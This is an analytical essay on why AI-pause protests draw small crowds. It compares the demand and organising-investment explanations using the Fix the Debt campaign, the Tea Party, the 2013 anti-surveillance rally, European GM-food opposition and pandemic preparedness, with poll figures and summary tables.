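In 2008 Peter Peterson, a co-founder of the investment firm Blackstone, promised $1 billion to a new foundation that would warn Americans about government debt. He had already written five books about his concerns, but by his own account they had done little to change the country's course. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A $1-Billion Call for Change* (2008), the foundation's president wanted to start a "full-fledged movement". The foundation planned to reach young people, business leaders and journalists through a documentary film, a website for teenagers and $1.5 million of speaking tours.

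The Peter G. Peterson Foundation had spent $253.9 million by March 2018, according to its *Ten Year Report*. That is about $25 million a year, or 40 times the combined budgets of PauseAI and PauseAI US, though some of it went on improving health care. The Nation's *Stacking the Deck*, a hostile account, estimates that Peterson had put half a billion dollars into the cause. The higher figure may include gifts he made before 2008 or money he had promised but not yet spent.

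Peterson's network also launched a campaign called Fix the Debt in July 2012. Its goal was for Congress to agree within a year on a "grand bargain" of higher taxes and cuts to Medicare and to Social Security, the public pension programme. VanderMey and Rapp (2013), in *Fix the Debt isn’t going anywhere*, reported that the campaign had nearly $45 million (roughly $60 million today), about 80 full-time staff and the support of 160 prominent executives.

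Fix the Debt's partner for young people was The Can Kicks Back. Fix the Debt provided nearly $200,000 to start it, according to a Politico investigation quoted in The Baffler's *Hip New Trend for the Young People*. In June 2013 the hedge fund manager Stan Druckenmiller gave the group $250,000, HuffPost's *Anti-Debt Group Happens To Be Nearly Broke* reports. The Daily Beast's *Anti-Debt Group Goes Broke* puts his share of that year's money at roughly 40%. If the $250,000 was his only gift, the group raised about $625,000 in 2013, or $850,000 in today's money, which is more than PauseAI and PauseAI US together spend in a year.

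Turnout was low. The Washington Examiner's *Young deficit hawks advocate through social media* reports that the launch event in Washington drew "dozens" of people. DU Clarion's *Millenials demand action on debt* (2013) reports that the group then toured 25 universities and that about 80 people came to a film and panel discussion at the University of Denver. If every stop drew as many, the tour reached about 2,000 people. By comparison, Step It Up launched with six graduates and no money, and inspired 1,400 climate events in 2007.

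The Can Kicks Back, an anti-debt group, promised that young people would show up and push Congress into a deal by 4 July 2013. Talking Points Memo's *Anti-Debt Group Is Pretty Much Broke* concluded that they "did not show up". By early 2014 the group was running out of cash, although its director said that old emails gave a misleading picture of its finances.

### Did the money go to organisers?

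Someone who favours the investment explanation could reply that little of this money paid for mass organising. Until January 2013, Fix the Debt mostly bought advertisements aimed at Washington and sent chief executives to lobby politicians. It then announced that it would turn to "grassroots-style organizing", six months before its deadline. Health Care for America Now, by contrast, had two years to build its network.

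Fix the Debt had about 40 staff outside Washington, spread over 23 states. That was fewer than two per state, but about six times as many organisers as PauseAI and PauseAI US could afford together. The timing of the hiring also fits poorly with the investment explanation. SourceWatch's *Fix the Debt's State Chapters* says the campaign hired staff in the states because its social media campaigns and local meetups had failed to produce a popular response. SourceWatch belongs to the Center for Media and Democracy, which campaigned against Fix the Debt, so its account of the campaign's reasons may not be fair.

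The youth group doesn't seem to have asked anyone to march. It wanted students to call members of Congress, write to President Obama and post family photographs with a hashtag, and it sent a man dressed as a giant can around Capitol Hill. If it invited nobody to march, reach in the turnout formula is zero. The 80 people in Denver came to hear a panel on the debt, so their number doesn't show how many students would have joined a demonstration.

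The petition is a better test of demand because signing one takes little effort. Fix the Debt wanted 10 million signatures and got 360,000, according to PR Watch's *Fix the Debt’s Last Harrumph* (2014), another publication of the Center for Media and Democracy. UPI's *Government, economy top two problems listed in Gallup poll* (2014) reports that 20% of Americans named the deficit or debt as the country's most important problem in January 2013. That was about 48 million adults, so at most one in 130 of them signed.

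A year later, only 8% named it. Fix the Debt, a very well-funded publicity campaign, had spent most of its money by then and still had not kept the issue in people's minds. The campaign might have done better at a different time, since the deficit was shrinking and a budget crisis had just passed.

People also disliked the benefit cuts proposed to reduce the debt. PR Watch cites polling in which 74% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats wanted to strengthen Social Security without cutting benefits. Fix the Debt was asking people who worried about the debt to support cuts that most of them opposed. The Baffler points out that such plans usually spared current pensioners and reduced what young people would get later. Trade unions and community groups organised against the campaign, and several of its state leaders resigned under pressure. The budget deal of December 2013 left Social Security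 and Medicare largely untouched.

The debt is therefore strong evidence that money cannot create a movement for something people don't want. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a pause is less unpopular than pension cuts. Four in five Americans told Gallup they would accept slower progress in return for safety rules. But as with the debt, people could worry about AI without wanting a pause if opponents persuaded them that a pause would deprive them of jobs or better medicine.

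### The spending protests that did fill the streets

A closely related issue had drawn large crowds four years earlier. The Tea Party, a conservative movement against government spending and taxes, began in February 2009. On 15 April, the tax filing deadline, between 440,000 and 810,000 people joined its rallies in more than 500 places, according to BSI Economics' *Do protests influence politicians?*.

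Tea Party supporters opposed the new president and were angry about his recent spending to fight the recession. The tax deadline also gave them an obvious day to protest. Fix the Debt, by contrast, had Wall Street executives asking for shared sacrifice. Public anxiety was also much higher in 2009. That April, 76% of Americans named an economic problem as the country's most important problem, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. But established conservative groups and Fox News promoted the Tea Party's rallies, so the movement was not purely spontaneous.

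Those rallies also provide some of the best evidence that turnout itself matters. In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues used rain to isolate the effect of attendance, as Wasow did for the riots of 1968. Places with good weather on 15 April later had a stronger local movement, more public support for Tea Party positions and more Republican votes in the 2010 elections. Drawing a few more people to a first event can make a local movement larger long afterwards. This strengthens the case for paying organisers, who, like good weather, can raise attendance at a first event without changing what people believe.

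### Why did only a few thousand march against surveillance?

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was secretly collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. A Pew Research Center poll in January 2014 found that 53% of Americans disapproved of the government's collection of phone and internet data and 40% approved.

The main protest, Stop Watching Us, took place in Washington on 26 October 2013. In Free Press' *We Rallied to Stop the Spying* (2013), one of the protest's organisers called it the largest protest against surveillance in American history and counted more than 3,000 people. As with the AI marches, the counts differ. Organisers quoted in LBCI's *Protesters march in Washington against NSA spying* (2013) said more than 2,000 people attended, while TheBlaze's *Hundreds Protest NSA & Mass Surveillance in Nation's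 Capital* (2013) reported only hundreds. The police gave no estimate.

More than 570,000 people had signed the coalition's petition. Even if all 3,000 marchers were among them, only one signatory in 190 came. PauseAI drew a larger share of its supporters in November 2026, when between 500 and 1,000 people marched after at least 20,000 had signed up. But many of the 2013 signatories lived thousands of miles from Washington, which made it harder for them to attend.

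Relative to population, PauseAI's 2026 London march was also about as large as the largest protest over one of the decade's biggest news stories. It drew between 9 and 18 in every million British adults, and the American protest's three thousand people were about 12 in every million American adults. This makes the AI turnout look fairly normal for an issue of this kind, though London is easier for most Britons to reach than Washington is for most Americans.

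Low demand and low investment in organising can each explain the small surveillance protest. One marcher told Democracy Now! (*Thousands March Against NSA Surveillance in D.C.*, 2013) that other people "just don't seem to be upset about it", which is the demand explanation. Most people whose records the NSA collected never noticed any effect. Some supporters of privacy may also have thought that protection from terrorism justified the programme.

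The investment explanation has some support too. Techdirt's *Thousands Rallied In DC This Weekend Against NSA Spying* (2013) says the coalition put the rally together in a very short time. Nobody seems to have published its budget. The coalition had more than 100 members, including groups, companies and public figures. If 100 of them had each lent one employee for a week, that would have been about two years of work, costing around $200,000 at $100,000 a year. This is less than half of PauseAI US's annual budget. The estimate is only a guess, but a few weeks of borrowed staff time could not have produced trained local groups like those of the nuclear freeze campaign.

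The size of the protest was also a poor guide to whether its cause would succeed. In June 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Court cases and pressure from technology companies contributed, so the marchers cannot take much credit. Still, a politician who dismissed the issue because only 3,000 people came would have misjudged it.

### Genetically modified food: small protests and a near-ban

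European campaigners against genetically modified (GM) food achieved even more with small protests. Companies began shipping GM crops to Europe in 1996. Over the next three years, opposition to GM food rose from 33% to 51% in Britain, from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece.

Governments and shops soon responded. From 1997, several countries banned GM crops that the European Union had approved. British supermarkets began removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products in 1998, and other large chains followed. In June 1999 five governments refused to approve any new GM crops, beginning a moratorium that lasted several years. Two decades later, European farmers grew GM crops on only about 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

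No known protest against genetic modification in Europe in the late 1990s drew tens of thousands of people. Activists instead staged small events that attracted cameras, such as dressing as superheroes to occupy offices of the biotechnology company Monsanto, or undressing at a World Food Summit. Someone judging public demand by turnout in 1998 would have concluded that very few people cared.

Opponents of GM food could act through their shopping, so they did not need to march. Someone who disliked GM tomato paste could buy another brand at no extra cost. Supermarkets lost little by dropping GM ingredients, which offered shoppers few benefits, and risked losing customers to rivals if they kept them. Campaigners could also block approvals across the European Union by persuading only a few governments, some of which included Green parties.

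Spending is hard to compare because environmental and consumer groups already had staff and members, and there is no reliable total for what they spent on GM food. Monsanto spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign in 1998, and opposition still grew. It is also unclear how much the activists changed people's minds. The mad cow crisis of 1996 had made Europeans distrust official assurances about food, and the announcement in early 1997 that a sheep, Dolly, had been cloned made genetic engineering seem more alarming, though neither event had anything to do with the safety of GM crops.

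AI campaigners could copy the anti-GM activists' small, eye-catching protests more easily than their consumer pressure. Many people value their chatbot more than shoppers valued GM tomato paste, and AI companies can rely on investors while they lose subscribers. A boycott such as QuitGPT is closer than a protest to what worked on supermarkets. If companies published the number of people who cancel their subscriptions, it might measure public demand better than the number who march.

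### Is low salience enough to keep people at home?

The national debt can rank among America's most or least urgent problems in polls, depending mostly on whether the pollster mentions it.

| Question | Share of Americans |
|---|---|
| Is the federal deficit a very big problem? (April 2026) | 64% |
| Will the national debt play a major role in your vote? (October 2026, likely voters) | 61% |
| What is the most important problem facing the country? (September 2026, share naming the deficit or debt) | 2% |

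The 64% comes from *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (Gracia and Shepard, 2026), and the 2% from Gallup. *National Debt Poll* (McMorris, 2026) reports the 61%, from a survey the Peterson Foundation commissioned. When a poll asks only about the debt, respondents don't have to weigh it against rent or immigration, and polls that ask only about AI have the same flaw.

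In the same Gallup survey, 1% of Americans named the advancement of computers or technology, the category closest to AI. This figure supports the view that AI has low salience, but Gallup began interviewing on 1 September, before most of that month's warnings about extinction.

But 1% of American adults is about 2.7 million people. A march of 100,000 would need only one in 27 of them, so a low percentage does not by itself explain a crowd of a few hundred. The environment also got 1%, yet hundreds of thousands of Americans have protested about climate change.

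Gallup's question can also miss strong feelings about things that people don't expect to lose. Almost nobody named Social Security or Medicare in September 2026, but millions of people would object if these programmes faced deep cuts. Fix the Debt met opposition when it proposed much smaller ones. Demand for a pause could be similarly dormant, although people who get a pension know more exactly what they would be defending.

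Climate change draws bigger crowds than the deficit even though fewer people call it a very big problem (39%, compared with 64%). One reason may be that concern about climate change is concentrated in one party. Gracia and Shepard found that 63% of Democrats but only 14% of Republicans considered it a very big problem, while the figures for the deficit were 66% and 62%. When an issue is tied to one side, campaigners can recruit through that side's unions, student groups and mailing lists. Concern about AI is more evenly spread between the parties, which helps campaigners in Congress but leaves them without such a network for recruiting marchers. PauseAI US is determined to avoid polarisation, which may make its marches smaller.

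### What the quiet issues share, and whether AI fits

Harm from the debt and from surveillance is spread across the whole population, and most people cannot name a way either has hurt them. In McMorris's report, 92% of voters worry about the debt's effect on prices, but no shopper can tell how much of her grocery bill is due to it. Extinction from AI would likewise affect everyone, and it has not happened. Losing a job to AI or living beside a data centre is more like the grievances that bring people to meetings.

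A clear remedy matters less than it seems. Stop Watching Us demanded an end to blanket surveillance, which Congress could have delivered with a single law, but its crowd was small. Pause campaigners also have a clear demand, but no single government can meet it for the whole world, and supporters have no date by which they will have won or lost. Opponents of GM food wanted a decision that their own government could take, and they had something useful to do in the meantime.

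Pandemic preparedness is an even quieter issue. Fewer than 0.5% of Americans named disease as the top problem in September 2026, and there seems never to have been a large march for better preparation. Low salience cannot be the whole reason. Covid-19 was among the most salient subjects of 2020, yet the best-known protests about it opposed restrictions that governments had already imposed. People who wanted more caution could stay at home, and joining a crowd would have defeated their purpose. Even so, the example is discouraging for campaigners who expect an AI disaster to bring a million people to Westminster, because some of those people might be protesting against the emergency measures.

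AI therefore resembles the issues that worry many people but draw few protesters more closely when campaigners talk about extinction than when they talk about jobs or data centres. Shifting the focus away from extinction might not increase turnout, though, since the broader march of December 2026 drew no more people than PauseAI's.

### How many of these cases does each explanation handle?

| Issue | Public concern | Campaign money | Largest known crowd | Better explanation |
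|---|---|---|---|---|
| National debt, 2012–13 | 20% called it the top problem | Nearly $45 million; about $0.6 million for the youth group | About 80 | Demand |
| Surveillance, 2013 | 53% disapproved | Perhaps $0.2 million in staff time (a guess) | Hundreds to just over 3,000 | Either |
| GM food in Europe, 1996–99 | 51% opposed in Britain, 65% in France | No reliable total | No known crowd in the tens of thousands | Neither |
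| Pandemic preparedness, 2026 | Under 0.5% called disease the top problem | No reliable total | No known march | Demand, weakly |

Low demand explains two of the four cases and could explain a third. Low investment in organising explains no case better than low demand does. Both explanations wrongly treat the small crowds at GM food protests as a failure that needs explaining.

This result overstates the case against the investment explanation, because only the debt campaign has a documented budget, and most of that money did not pay for organisers. No funder in any of the four cases spent several years building local groups around a remedy that people already liked.

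All four cases were also included because their protests were small, which excludes any issue that drew few protesters until someone paid for organisers. Fridays for Future and the nuclear freeze have the opposite bias, since they were included because their protests were large. It would be fairer to start with the more than 40 problems in Gallup's table, whatever their turnout, and record the largest protest and the organising budget for each.
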